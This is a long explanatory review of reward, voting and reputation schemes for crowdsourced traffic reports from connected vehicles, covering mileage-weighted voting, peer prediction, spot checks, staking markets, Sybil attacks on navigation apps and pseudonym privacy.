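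Votes can count equally or in proportion to VVMT. Weighting lets a unit decide with fewer vehicles and gives long-standing contributors a larger share of the reward, but it also gives a few vehicles much of the voting power. Suppose four lorries cover 400 miles twice a week and 16 commuters drive 20 miles on each of 240 days. After a year, each lorry has 41,600 miles and each commuter has 4,800. The four lorries together have 68 percent of the voting weight, enough to outvote all 16 commuters. If all 20 vehicles agreed, each lorry would get about 17 points of a 100-point reward and each commuter about 2. Suo and colleagues suggest giving police cars and ambulances high scores too, but acknowledge that this would make them attractive targets for hackers.

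### Payoffs and Proposition 1

In the journal version's voting game, each eligible driver can vote honestly, cheat or abstain. Voting reduces a driver's payoff by *c*. Voters on the winning side receive a reward *R*, and a cheat on the losing side incurs a penalty *P*. Cheating also reduces driver *i*'s payoff by *V*ᵢ, which represents how much she values her integrity.

| | Honest side wins | Cheats win |
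|---|---|---|
| **Vote honestly** | *R* − *c* | −*c* or less |
| **Cheat** | −*P* − *c* − *V*ᵢ | *R* − *c* − *V*ᵢ |
| **Abstain** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the reward is €1, voting costs 10 cents and the penalty is €2. A driver who values her integrity at 95 cents loses 5 cents by cheating even if the cheats win, so she would never cheat for this reward. A driver who values his at 50 cents gains 40 cents if the cheats win and loses €2.60 if they don't. He would have to be about 87 percent sure of winning before cheating was better than abstaining.

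Proposition 1 concerns pure strategies, in which each driver settles on one course of action. It states that universal cheating is not a Nash equilibrium if the share of eligible voters who would never cheat for the reward is greater than

1 − votes required / eligible voters

With 20 eligible voters and 12 votes required, this share is 1 − 12/20, or 40 percent. If nine drivers would never cheat and so abstain from voting for a false event, the other 11 are one vote short, and each of them would do better by abstaining too. If only eight would never cheat, the other 12 can confirm the false event themselves, and none of them gains by backing out.

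One driver who would never cheat is enough to rule out universal cheating, since she would abstain. The 40 percent condition is more useful because it also rules out successful cheating by smaller groups. If at most 11 drivers would cheat, they can win only when somebody else votes honestly and brings the total number of votes to 12. That voter would lose, and so would do better to abstain. So there is no pure equilibrium in which the cheats win.

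Real drivers may not reach an equilibrium, though, because they can't know how strangers will vote. Suppose 11 cheats vote yes and five honest drivers vote no. The unit confirms the false event because 69 percent of the 16 votes are yes. If the five honest drivers hadn't voted, the total would have been below the required 12 and the unit would have confirmed nothing, so honest votes can help the cheats. With six honest votes, the cheats have 65 percent and lose. An authority could prevent this problem by requiring 12 yes votes instead of 12 votes of any kind.

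Universal abstention also remains an equilibrium, as the proof allows. If nobody else votes, a single vote can't reach the required 12, and the driver who casts it loses 10 cents. Raising the number of votes required makes this start-up problem worse. It matters less if cars vote automatically, because *c* is then close to zero.

The second problem is that blocking a true event takes fewer drivers than inventing one. If all 20 vote, seven no votes keep the yes votes below two-thirds. The condition in Proposition 1 can hold while 11 drivers are willing to cheat, and that is more than enough to stop the authority from learning about a real crash.

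### The link between miles and integrity

The argument for the threshold depends on the assumption that drivers with more verified miles are less willing to cheat. Suppose 40 vehicles are near an event and 14 of their drivers, or 35 percent, would never cheat. If the threshold admits 20 vehicles, including nine of those 14, the share rises to 45 percent and meets the condition. If miles are unrelated to honesty, the threshold would admit only about seven of the 14, so the share would stay at about 35 percent and the cheats could still win.

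A mileage threshold can help even if verified miles aren't linked to honesty, because it reduces the number of voters. With 40 eligible voters and 12 votes required, more than 70 percent of voters must be unwilling to cheat. With 20 eligible voters, more than 40 percent must be. But the authority could get the same protection by letting all 40 vote and requiring 24 votes, so this benefit isn't evidence that verified miles identify honest drivers.

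There are reasons to doubt the link. Taxi drivers travel more than most people, but they also stand to gain more from an empty road and, as Xu and colleagues pointed out, can easily coordinate by radio. A driver with a low score may just have bought the car recently. Drivers risk losing their miles only if the authority takes them away after a false vote.

Suo and colleagues' main defence is that an attacker has to pay for the miles. Their early paper models this by treating the attackers as one group, which compares the value of winning with the cost of making its vehicles eligible. The group does not know how many honest vehicles will vote, and any number up to a maximum *N* is equally likely. If the threshold is *T* miles, each mile costs *C* and winning is worth *B*, the group's expected gain from using *s* vehicles is

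*s* × (2*B*/*N* − *T* × *C*)

An attack therefore pays only if *B* is greater than *T* × *C* × *N* / 2. With a threshold of 240 miles, a cost of 50 cents a mile and up to 20 honest voters, the prize has to exceed $1,200.

The formula assumes that attackers win if they have at least half as many vehicles as the honest side, which gives them a third of all votes. Under the two-thirds rule, they need roughly that many to block a true event. To confirm a false event, they need twice as many vehicles as the honest side, and the same calculation gives a minimum prize of $4,800. The scheme is better protected against false alarms than the paper's formula implies, but no better against suppressed reports.

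Both figures assume that attackers drive only to gain miles. A haulage company whose lorries already use the highway pays almost nothing extra, because it gains miles as honest drivers do, on trips it would make anyway. If its additional cost is 1 cent a mile, the minimum prize for blocking an event falls from $1,200 to $24. The formula also assigns the whole cost of the miles to a single attack. If the vehicles keep their miles and vote falsely ten times, the cost per attack falls to a tenth.

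Suo and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold to the traffic density and the attackers' likely prize. Raising it from 240 to 2,400 miles would increase the minimum prize tenfold, but the 20-mile commuter would have to wait 120 working days to vote instead of 12. They acknowledge that the argument covers only attackers who care about profit, not a state or terrorist group that wants to disrupt traffic whatever the expense.

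### The simulated highway

In the early version of the paper, Suo and colleagues tested the vote in a computer simulation of a two-lane stretch of Interstate 80 in Wyoming. Each run lasted 1,000 seconds and had 200 vehicles travelling at up to 60 mph, with a radio range of 500 metres. Traffic density was 35 to 45 vehicles per mile, close to the road's capacity. The researchers varied the share of malicious vehicles from 10 to 50 percent and the number of votes required from five to twelve.

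They compared voting open to every vehicle with voting restricted by VVMT. They also varied how much the attackers valued winning, because attackers with more to gain would travel further to become eligible. An "invalid event" was either a false event that the unit confirmed or a true one that it failed to confirm.

| Voting rule | Invalid events when half the vehicles are malicious |
|---|---|
| Open to every vehicle | more than 80% |
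| VVMT required, prize at 70% of its maximum value | about 70% |
| VVMT required, prize at 30% of its maximum value | less than 30% |

Simple arithmetic shows how such large differences can arise. Suppose a unit receives 12 votes drawn at random from a group of vehicles, half of them malicious, and the malicious ones always vote against the truth. The unit needs at least nine honest votes to confirm a true event, which happens only about 7 percent of the time. If the threshold excludes seven out of ten malicious vehicles and no honest ones, malicious vehicles make up 23 percent of the remaining voters, and the unit confirms a true event about 71 percent of the time.

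But if the threshold also excludes seven out of ten honest vehicles, the remaining voters are again half malicious and the benefit disappears. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the vote works better when the threshold removes attackers, but it provides no evidence about whether a real threshold would remove more attackers than honest drivers. The journal version sets the share of drivers who would never cheat at 30, 50 or 70 percent, figures the researchers also chose rather than measured.

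The number of correct events the unit confirmed showed a similar pattern. With five votes required and 10 percent of vehicles malicious, it confirmed about 80 a minute under either rule. When half were malicious, it confirmed ten a minute with open voting and just over 20 with the VVMT requirement, which was still only about a quarter of the earlier rate.

Raising the number of required votes from five to twelve added almost a second to the decision, while the VVMT requirement, which restricted who could vote, added less than half a second. At 35 vehicles per mile, confirmation took between about 0.5 and 2 seconds. At 45 vehicles per mile, the longest time fell to about 1.5 seconds because votes arrived faster. A car at 60 mph travels 27 metres in a second, so these delays hardly matter when sending an ambulance or warning drivers a kilometre back.

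### The real highway

The real Interstate 80 would produce votes much more slowly than the simulated one. USDOT's *ITS Deployment* describes plans for about 75 roadside units along 402 miles, with radios in around 400 vehicles. Even if all 400 were on the road at once, there would be only about one per mile, compared with at least 35 in the simulation.

USDOT (2025) reports that equipping the whole corridor would have cost too much, so Wyoming put its units at critical points, where each covered a radius of up to 1,000 metres, and used satellite communication elsewhere. One unit's range includes about 1.2 miles of road, so on average at most one or two equipped vehicles would be nearby. If 20 equipped vehicles an hour passed the unit and all were eligible, it would need 36 minutes to collect 12 votes, by which time an ambulance should have arrived.

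All 75 units together could cover at most 93 miles, less than a quarter of the corridor. A lorry can still link the signatures on either side of a gap, because the scheme needs nothing in between. But if the units stand close together at dangerous points and far apart elsewhere, the share of signatures a driver collects is a poor measure of distance. A driver who crosses a short stretch with ten units would get credit for 53 miles.

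An authority could require only two or three votes on a quiet road, but then two or three attackers might be enough to confirm a false event. The authority could also rely on trusted vehicles. According to USDOT, about 100 of the planned vehicles belonged to Wyoming's own fleet, including snowploughs and highway patrol cars, and at least 150 were heavy trucks that regularly used the road. A report from a patrol car would probably settle whether an event was real without a vote. The scheme's designers intended it for the early years of deployment, but with trusted vehicles, those are the years when it would depend least on private drivers' reputations.

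### Presence and useful data

VVMT measures where a vehicle has been more than how much it has helped. A car that sends only its position and speed at each roadside unit earns the same miles as one that also reports ice, debris and a broken-down van. On a rural road without these units, a driver could supply the only reports available and earn no miles.

The score also rewards driving itself. Suo and colleagues contrast VVMT with ordinary miles travelled, which planners can use to charge drivers for adding to congestion. They want VVMT to encourage people to use connected roads. An authority that offered valuable privileges for VVMT could end up rewarding extra rush-hour trips that it also charges drivers for.

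They address the first problem by giving more points for important data, such as crash reports, than for weather reports. The immediate reward already does some of this. However, the paper's analysis treats all data as equally important and leaves different rates for later work. Setting those rates would be difficult because the value of a report depends on who receives it. As Suo and colleagues note, an emergency service may care most about the location of a crash, while a freight company may care most about the weather along its route.

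A lasting record also conflicts with privacy. Each location signature names a public key, so a vehicle that changes its pseudonym can't simply continue the same chain. Suo and colleagues report that most vehicles in the American pilots received 20 pseudonym certificates, based on an average of two hours' driving a day, while taxis could hold 60 per validity period. They suggest cryptographic methods that hide identities as a possible solution but don't include one in the scheme.

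We don't know how drivers would respond to this scheme, because the simulated vehicles followed preset rules and no real driver chose whether to collect signatures or vote. Suo and colleagues argue that points would motivate people, citing Waze's ranks and research showing that people like others to see them behaving well. But the interviews with Waze users give little sign that they share information for points, and a VVMT score stored in a car is less visible to others than a Waze user's crown on the map.

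Nobody appears to have published a road trial of Proof of Travel since the journal version came out. Other researchers have proposed travel records for different purposes, such as letting owners of electric cars prove their mileage to a tax office without revealing their routes. The law would require those owners to keep a record, so the proposal doesn't address whether drivers would keep one voluntarily.

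## Making honest reports pay

Suppose a driver on the way to the airport reports a false traffic jam to keep the road ahead empty. If the road authority pays for reports, the driver also earns a reward. The payment got the driver to report, but the authority would have been better off without the report.

### Taking part, taking care and telling the truth

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes two obstacles to collecting people's observations. People contribute too little, and those who do contribute may not be honest. The paper also considers effort, since someone can report without having looked properly. Rewards for road reports should therefore encourage drivers to take part, observe carefully and tell the truth.

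A flat payment per report encourages drivers to take part but gives them no reason to take care. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that people who earn a reward just for participating may not answer carefully, or even meaningfully. A flat payment doesn't encourage honesty either, since false reports earn it too. The airport driver may have watched the road closely, because knowing that it was clear made the lie worth telling. To deter lying, the authority needs a way to tell true reports from false ones.

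Drivers can also gain by hiding a hazard. In *Secured Data Sharing and Storage System for Intelligent Transportation System*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe a driver on one road who conceals a crash on another. Other drivers keep choosing the road with the crash, which puts them at risk and leaves the first driver's road emptier.

### Three ways to check a report

The quickest check is whether a report is physically plausible. A roadside unit can compare the distance between a car's last two positions with its claimed speed, or discard a message from a car claiming to travel at 500 metres per second. As van der Heijden and colleagues explain, this works even if most nearby cars are malicious, because the unit checks each sender separately. But the limits have to be loose enough to accept drivers who really are speeding, so a liar can choose values just inside them. A false report of a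 traffic jam is also physically plausible, so the check would expose the airport driver only if the car's own status messages showed it moving freely through the supposed jam.

The unit can also compare a vehicle's report with those of other vehicles nearby. If the surrounding cars are doing 80 km/h, a report of stationary traffic is probably false. This check usually needs an honest majority nearby. If several attackers surround an honest car, its reports will look like the false ones. On a quiet road, there may be no other reports to compare with.

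Later evidence is often the most convincing. A maintenance crew may find the reported ice, or the next ten cars may drive straight through the reported jam. This evidence comes too late to prevent a false warning, but the authority can warn drivers immediately and decide on payment later. It still has to allow for hazards that disappear, because an honest report of a fallen branch will look false if somebody moves the branch before the crew arrives.

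### Paying for agreement with the majority

An authority with no crew or camera to check reports may be tempted to treat the majority's answer as the truth and pay drivers who agree with it. The Proof of Travel vote does this by rewarding the winning side. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use a similar rule in a reputation score. Drivers rate the data they receive, and their reputation falls with the squared gap between their ratings and the consensus.

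Suppose ten equally reputable drivers rate a report of oil on the road. Nine haven't noticed any oil and rate the report 0, while one has skidded on the oil and rates the report 1. The consensus is 0.1. The squared gap from the consensus is 0.81 for the driver who was right and 0.01 for each of the others, so the rule penalises the only accurate rating the most.

Zhang and colleagues simulated their system using the recorded journeys of Beijing taxis. A malicious tenth of the participants behaved well for 12 hours, then submitted correct data and ratings only 10 percent of the time. Their average reputation fell to about 20 percent of honest participants' average, or 10 percent with double the penalty for disagreeing with the consensus. But the other nine-tenths were honest and were right 90 percent of the time, so the consensus was usually correct. The simulation doesn't test what happens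 when the majority is wrong.

Paying for agreement also rewards laziness. If a road has a hazard on one trip in 50, a driver who always answers "nothing there" will agree with careful drivers 98 percent of the time, so checking for hazards would barely increase her pay.

### Peer prediction

Even a careful driver may have a reason to lie when the authority pays for agreement. Suppose one car in seven slips on a bridge, and a car has a 40 percent chance of slipping if the one before it slipped but only a 10 percent chance if it didn't. The authority asks every driver what happened and pays $1 if the answer matches the next driver's.

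A driver whose car has just slipped knows that the next car probably won't slip. If the next driver is honest, the first driver earns an average of 40 cents for reporting the slip and 60 cents for denying it. The payments therefore discourage slip reports, which the authority needs most.

Peer prediction, the method that Miller and colleagues propose, treats each report as a forecast of another person's report. The authority works out the forecast from its own statistics. If a driver reports a slip, the forecast gives the next driver a 40 percent chance of reporting one. If she reports no slip, the forecast is 10 percent. The authority then scores the forecast with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who states her true beliefs. One such rule is

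score = 2 × probability given to what happened − sum of the squares of all the probabilities

For a forecast of 40 percent, the sum of the squares is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If the next driver reports a slip, the score is 0.80 − 0.52, or 0.28. With one point worth $1, the payments are:

| Driver's report | Next driver reports a slip | Next driver reports no slip |
|---|---|---|
| **Slip** | 28 cents | 68 cents |
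| **No slip** | −62 cents | 98 cents |

A driver who has slipped now expects 52 cents if she admits it (0.4 × 28 + 0.6 × 68) and 34 cents if she denies it. One who hasn't slipped expects 82 cents for the truth and 64 cents for a lie. In both cases, honesty pays 18 cents more. Drivers don't have to calculate this, but they have to trust that honesty pays more on average, even when a particular honest report earns little.

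The gap between the average scores for honest and false reports can be small. In an example that Miller and colleagues work through with a logarithmic rule, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. The authority can multiply all payments by the same number to widen the gap, and add a constant to avoid negative payments, without making lying worthwhile.

The authority has to pay more if drivers also need a reason to check for slip. In the bridge example, a driver who always reports "no slip" without checking earns an average of 75 cents, and one who checks and reports honestly earns 78. If a driver values the effort of checking at 5 cents, the 3-cent gain is too small, and the authority has to roughly double the payments. Miller and colleagues prove that multiplying the payments by a large enough number can cover any fixed cost of observing, provided that others observe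 and report honestly. A car that detects wheel slip by itself doesn't need this extra incentive.

### What peer prediction assumes

For this to work, the driver must expect the next driver to be honest and must share the authority's view of the odds. Suppose a driver slips and then sees a gritting lorry heading for the bridge. She knows that the next car now has only a 10 percent chance of slipping, but the authority's forecast doesn't account for the lorry. She would earn 64 cents on average by reporting the slip and 82 cents by denying it. Miller and colleagues suggest letting people report such extra information separately, but this would be hard to do while driving.

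*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains that these methods also assume people gain nothing from a report except the payment. That assumption fails for someone who gives a restaurant a good review to bring it customers, and for the airport driver, who wants an empty road.

The authority can try to offset such motives by raising its payments. If a false report about the bridge is worth $5 to a driver, the 18-cent advantage of honesty has to grow about 28-fold. The difference between the best and worst payments for a single report would then be about $44. This is an expensive way to deter a few liars, because the larger payments would apply to everyone.

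The method's budget can balance if each driver's payment comes from another driver whose report does not affect the amount. But if all drivers are equally accurate, each then expects to gain nothing overall. The payments still encourage care and honesty, but drivers need a separate reason to take part.

### When everyone gives the same answer

If every driver reports "no slip" regardless of what happened, each earns 98 cents, compared with an average of 78 cents when everyone is honest. A driver who then reports a real slip gets only 68 cents, so nobody gains by being the first to tell the truth. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which reports don't depend on what people have seen.

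Experiments give different results on how often people fall into this pattern. Kong and colleagues describe one on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort, though, and nobody had told the participants that honesty could be an equilibrium. Other experiments found mostly truthful reporting. Still, an authority should hesitate to add a complicated reward where drivers already report honestly.

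*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a way to remove the reward for lazy agreement. Two people each answer several similar questions. They gain a point if they agree on the same question, but lose one if their answers to different questions match. In the bridge example, two honest drivers who cross on the same morning agree 83 percent of the time. Their reports from unrelated mornings would match 76 percent of the time because slips are uncommon. At $1 a point, each driver earns the difference, about 7 cents on average. If both always say "no slip", their answers always match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

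Shnayder and colleagues extended this approach to questions with more than two possible answers. They proved that no other way of reporting pays more than honesty and that ignoring what one saw always pays less. Their method works with as few as two people and three questions. But the questions must be alike and independent, which is hard to arrange on roads. Bridges in the same valley tend to freeze on the same mornings, so honest reports about different bridges would match more often and earn less.

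A different design, in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), leaves the uninformative equilibria in place but makes them pay nothing. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) pointed out in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that if the designer doesn't know how common each answer should be, people who all swap "yes" and "no" can earn as much as people who tell the truth. A road authority would quickly notice such a swap because it knows that most cars don't slip.

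Drivers are more likely to agree on something that is easy to see. Suppose they all report a slip whenever the dashboard thermometer shows less than 3°C, which happens on one morning in seven. Their reports match 100 percent of the time on the same morning and 76 percent of the time on unrelated mornings, so each driver earns about 24 cents, compared with 7 cents for honestly reporting actual slips.

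*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this problem is general. If people can observe an easy cue as well as the thing that matters, a method that relies only on their reports, and doesn't know in advance how those reports should be related, can't guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward. This is a serious objection to using peer prediction for ice, fog or congestion, because drivers can guess all three from the weather or the time of day.

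### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues propose a simpler scheme, in which the organiser obtains trusted reports for a random sample of cases and pays people in those cases according to whether their reports agree with the trusted ones. People whose cases aren't checked get a fixed payment. Honesty is then the best choice whatever other people do, so there is no lazy equilibrium. They prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted reports than any of the peer-prediction methods they examined would need, when combined with checks, to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. They had already used such a system for three years for peer grading in a large class.

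Peer prediction is still useful where checks are expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a measure of how much checking a peer-prediction method could replace. A score of 1 means the method does as well as checking every task, and 0 means it does no better than random payment.

Reports about roads are easier to check than opinions of essays or restaurants, because a patrol car or camera can often confirm whether a jam exists. The share of reports an authority has to check depends on what a liar stands to gain and lose. If a false jam is worth $5 to the airport driver and the authority checks one report in 20, the penalty has to be at least $100 to deter the lie. The commuter whose good standing was worth $9.90 would risk losing it for $5 unless the authority checked more than half of such reports. The authority could concentrate its checks on reports that would divert a lot of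 traffic, because those benefit a liar most.

### When scores lead to privileges

A privilege such as a toll discount usually requires a minimum score, which can undo a scoring rule's incentive for honesty. Suppose the payments in the bridge example are points, and a driver who has just slipped on the bridge needs 90 more to keep her discount. An honest report earns at most 68 points, so she would certainly lose the discount. A false report gives her a 60 percent chance of earning 98 points and keeping it.

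Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Most existing methods guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score, which is enough if the reward rises in proportion to the score. One solution is to turn the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize. In the bridge example, a score of −62 could give a 0 percent chance and a score of 98 a 100 percent chance. A driver who has slipped would then win 71 percent of the time if she is honest and 60 percent if she lies.

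The drawback of the lottery is that a careless driver may win by luck while a careful one loses, so the result measures each driver's care less accurately. Zhang and colleagues reduce the effect of luck by dividing the questions into groups, running a lottery for each group and averaging the results. An authority could do something similar by basing privileges on many small lotteries over a year.

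### VCash: staking reputation on a report

Tian, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Vcash*, combine rewards, reputation and later evidence in a market for traffic reports. Each vehicle starts with the same amount of an artificial currency, vehicle cash, which also serves as its reputation. Roadside units run the market in their area:

1. A vehicle that reports an event stakes a fixed share of its remaining cash on it. The market ignores reports with too small a stake.
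2. If several vehicles report the same event, the market accepts it and warns other vehicles in the area, charging each a small fee.
3. The vehicles that reported the event share the fees in proportion to their stakes.
4. Vehicles that later pass the spot and find nothing there can stake cash on a report that the event is over. If enough of them agree, the market cancels the event and gives them the original reporters' stakes.
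5. A vehicle that wrongly reports that an event is over loses its stake.

Suppose the share is 10 percent and a vehicle starts with 100 units. It loses 10 units for its first false report, 9 for its second and 8.1 for its third. After 22 false reports, it has less than 10 units left and can no longer stake much.

Tian and colleagues tested the market on a simulated 5-kilometre ring road with 10, 20 or 30 vehicles per kilometre. The malicious vehicles worked together, each reporting a false event every second. False events surged at first, but after about 100 seconds none were left. A rival scheme, in which vehicles rate one another individually, had a smaller surge but kept accepting some false events for much longer. Under VCash, the surge was smaller with more traffic and larger when the market required more reports to cancel an event.

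These attackers were unusually reckless and kept lying until they had almost nothing left, but the airport driver needs to lie only once. In 100 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2 kilometres, which may be all the clear road the driver wanted. The stake deters such a lie only if the driver values the lost cash more than the time saved.

The rules can also penalise honest drivers. When a crew clears a real crash, the drivers who reported it lose their stakes to the vehicles that confirm the crash is gone. The reporters profit only if they have already collected more in fees than they staked. On a quiet road, where few cars pay for the warning, an honest driver may lose money, even though theirs may be the only report available.

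VCash also tries to make drivers take part. A driver who never reports anything still pays for warnings, and should eventually run out of cash and lose access to them. Tian and colleagues argue that this would drive out free riders, but they didn't simulate it. Running out might take a long time. They set the total fee at "one in ten thousand" per second. If that means a ten-thousandth of a unit, 100 units would last about 278 hours of driving, or nine months at an hour a day. An authority would also have to be willing to withhold safety warnings from drivers who had run out.

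### Attackers who learn

*Evaluating Reputation Management Schemes of Internet of Vehicles*, a second 2019 study by Tian, Gao and colleagues, lets attackers improve their strategies, whereas most simulations give them a fixed plan. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well become more common in a population. The simulated network had 100,000 vehicles, 100 of them dishonest. Each dishonest vehicle chose to send between 1 and 100 false reports in 5,000 seconds and tried to keep those reports on the system for as long as possible.

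Each report starts with a score equal to its sender's reputation and loses a point whenever another vehicle finds nothing at the reported location. When the score reaches zero, the system deletes the report and lowers the sender's reputation. The system removes a vehicle whose reputation reaches zero, but the owner can come back with a new account and copy a strategy that has done better than average.

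The study lists linear, exponential and logarithmic score cuts as possible penalties for false reports, and the choice could affect how soon a vehicle is excluded. A vehicle that starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each false report reaches zero after five. One that loses half its score each time falls faster at first but never reaches zero, so the system would need a cut-off above zero. The published results compare different starting scores but not these penalties.

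In the three cases shown, the attackers settled on sending 91 to 97 false reports, about one every 51 to 55 seconds. More forgiving systems took longer to settle and suffered more damage. Attackers who kept their original strategies did far less harm than those who learned, so tests with attackers who don't learn can make a reputation system look safer than it is.

The attackers probably became so aggressive because they had little to lose if an account was removed. Larger score cuts would not change that unless a new identity were expensive to obtain. A high starting score also let a vehicle survive more punishments and kept each false report on the system for longer. An authority could set separate limits on how many punishments a vehicle can survive and how long its reports stay on the system. It should also test how many honest drivers with faulty sensors a strict system would exclude,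 which the study doesn't measure.

### False traffic on crowdsourced maps

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze infer congestion from the speeds of users' phones, so an attacker can fake a jam without submitting a report. People have done this with Sybil attacks, either by moving many phones slowly along a street or by running software that imitates phones in slow-moving cars.

Fake jams are easiest to create on quiet roads. Suppose five real drivers are travelling at 50 km/h and an attacker adds 45 phones moving at 5 km/h. The average speed drops to 9.5 km/h, which looks like a serious jam. With 500 real drivers, the same 45 phones would lower the average only to about 46 km/h.

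Comparing phones' reports with one another doesn't help when most of the phones belong to the attacker. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that voting and reputation systems are both vulnerable to Sybil attacks, while checks on each device alone are not, but are less precise. Researchers have also proposed having phones confirm that they have been physically close to other phones, which software imitations cannot do. A cart full of real phones would pass this test, but might stand out because the phones always travel together. A roadside camera or a patrol car could confirm whether the reports are true without relying on phones.

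Map companies publish little about how many false reports they receive or catch. Most measurements of defences come from researchers' own experiments and simulations, which show that some attacks can be detected but don't measure how often drivers detour around jams that don't exist.

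## Keeping a lasting record without tracking the driver

A road authority can reward five years of honest reports only if it knows they came from the same driver. But if it links a report of ice outside a clinic on Monday to a report of a crash near a courthouse on Tuesday, it learns where that driver goes. Reputation therefore conflicts with location privacy, which requires that nobody can link a vehicle's acts over time. Proof of Travel, by Suo and colleagues, favours reputation because each roadside signature in a chain includes the vehicle's public key. The security systems that connected vehicles already use favour privacy.

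### How cars change pseudonyms

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American design. A car broadcasts its status up to ten times a second and signs each message with a pseudonym certificate, which contains no real-world identity. Each car holds at least 20 certificates that are valid for the same week and might switch between them every five minutes.

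Different organisations share the work of issuing certificates. One knows which car is asking but can't read the certificates it passes on. Another creates the certificates but doesn't know which car will receive them. At least two organisations would have to collude to track a car.

An earlier trial used a separate certificate for every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, and most would have expired while the car was parked. Making 20 certificates valid at once saves storage, but a hacker who controls one car can then pose as 20 cars, enough to get false data past a roadside unit that requires 12 matching reports. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) proposes detecting these fake cars from the routes that vehicles sign, so this defence also needs location records.

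Europe's approach depends more on distance. According to ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on pseudonym change management* (2018), an industry consortium recommends that a car first change its pseudonym 800 to 1,500 metres into a trip, and again after at least another 800 metres plus two to six minutes. This is meant to split at least 95 percent of trips into three parts, so that an observer can't connect a driver's home with the destination.

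A new pseudonym does little to hide a car on an empty road. If one pseudonym disappears and another appears three metres further on at the same speed, an observer can easily guess that they belong to the same car. ETSI describes two remedies. Cars can stop broadcasting for a few seconds after a change, although this also hides them from drivers who need to avoid them. They can also change together in a "mix zone", such as a busy junction, where an observer loses track of which car is which.

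Neither remedy is reliable. *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) found that eavesdroppers could link 68 percent of successive pseudonyms across mix zones. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) reports a real-world experiment in which tracking succeeded 40 percent of the time with two listening stations and 90 percent with eight. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) cites research in which extra details in the messages, such as vehicle size, made it possible to track up to 80 percent of vehicles.

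A reputation score would be another such detail. Suppose 20 cars change pseudonyms together at a junction, and each broadcasts a score between 1 and 1,000. If scores are spread evenly, a car has a 98 percent chance of being the only one with its score, so an observer can recognize it after the change. With five equally common levels, about four cars would share each level. If the cars broadcast only whether they had passed a threshold, and half had, each would share its result with about nine others.

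Drivers with unusual records would still stand out. If 19 of the 20 cars pass, the one that fails is as easy to follow as before. A mileage score such as VVMT would also help an observer tell a long-distance lorry from a commuter's car.

### The price of a fresh start

An authority could protect privacy by letting each new identity start without a history, but a driver could then escape a bad record by taking a new identity. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) analysed this problem for websites, where getting a new name takes a few keystrokes.

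In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name.

If people can't change names, the community can deter cheating by punishing whoever cheated in the last round and cooperating with everyone else. But if they can change names freely, a cheat can take the payoff of 2, change names and get the same welcome as any newcomer. To prevent this, the community has to treat newcomers worse than established members, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". In their version, established members often cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway.

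The community could try to spare honest newcomers by punishing them only when somebody cheated in the previous round. But in a large population, somebody will cheat by mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are many players and a small chance of mistakes, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than paying dues. If newcomers replace a tenth of the members each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 a round instead of 1.

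The cost to a newcomer on the roads could be larger. Suppose a false report of a jam is worth $5 to a driver, and good standing is worth 20 cents a trip. If the authority catches every lie but liars can register again, it has to make all newcomers, including honest ones, wait at least 25 trips for good standing, because a shorter wait would cost a liar less than $5. If it catches only one lie in five, the wait has to be at least 125 trips, or more than 12 weeks of commuting.

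Charging newcomers a fee could replace the wait, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy drivers would keep some poorer ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single name for life in each community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is but doesn't learn which name she gets. Friedman and Resnick compare this to the intermediary signing a sealed envelope that holds a sheet of carbon paper and a letter with the name on it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the applicant can later show without revealing who she is.

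This works well for a chess website. But a car that kept one name for life would broadcast it everywhere it went, and an observer who saw the car leave a driveway could work out who owned it.

Cars can't change identities as easily as website users can. In the American system, a device can't get more than one set of certificates for the same period, so a driver would need another approved device to start a new record. A bad record can therefore follow a driver through every change of pseudonym, if some organisation keeps it.

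### Whose score is it?

Certificates belong to a car's onboard unit, so the simplest approach is to attach the score to the car. This causes problems when the driver switches cars or someone else takes over the car.

A driver who buys a new car becomes a newcomer again, even after ten years of honest reports. The authority could move the score from the old car to the new one, but it would need a register that links scores to owners.

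The buyer of a used car would inherit its score. A good score would raise the price, and someone who planned to send false reports could buy a car with a good score. A bad score would penalise an honest buyer. The authority could reset the score at each sale, but then a driver could clear a bad record by selling the car to a relative.

Someone who rents a car for two days has little reason to protect its score. The rental company does have a reason, but it can't control what customers report. It can only make sure that the sensors work and that automatic sharing stays on.

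A driver visiting from another region looks like a newcomer even after years of good conduct at home. If regions recognised each other's scores, the driver's home authority would learn about the trip whenever the host region asked it for the score. This wouldn't happen if the car could prove its standing without contacting that authority.

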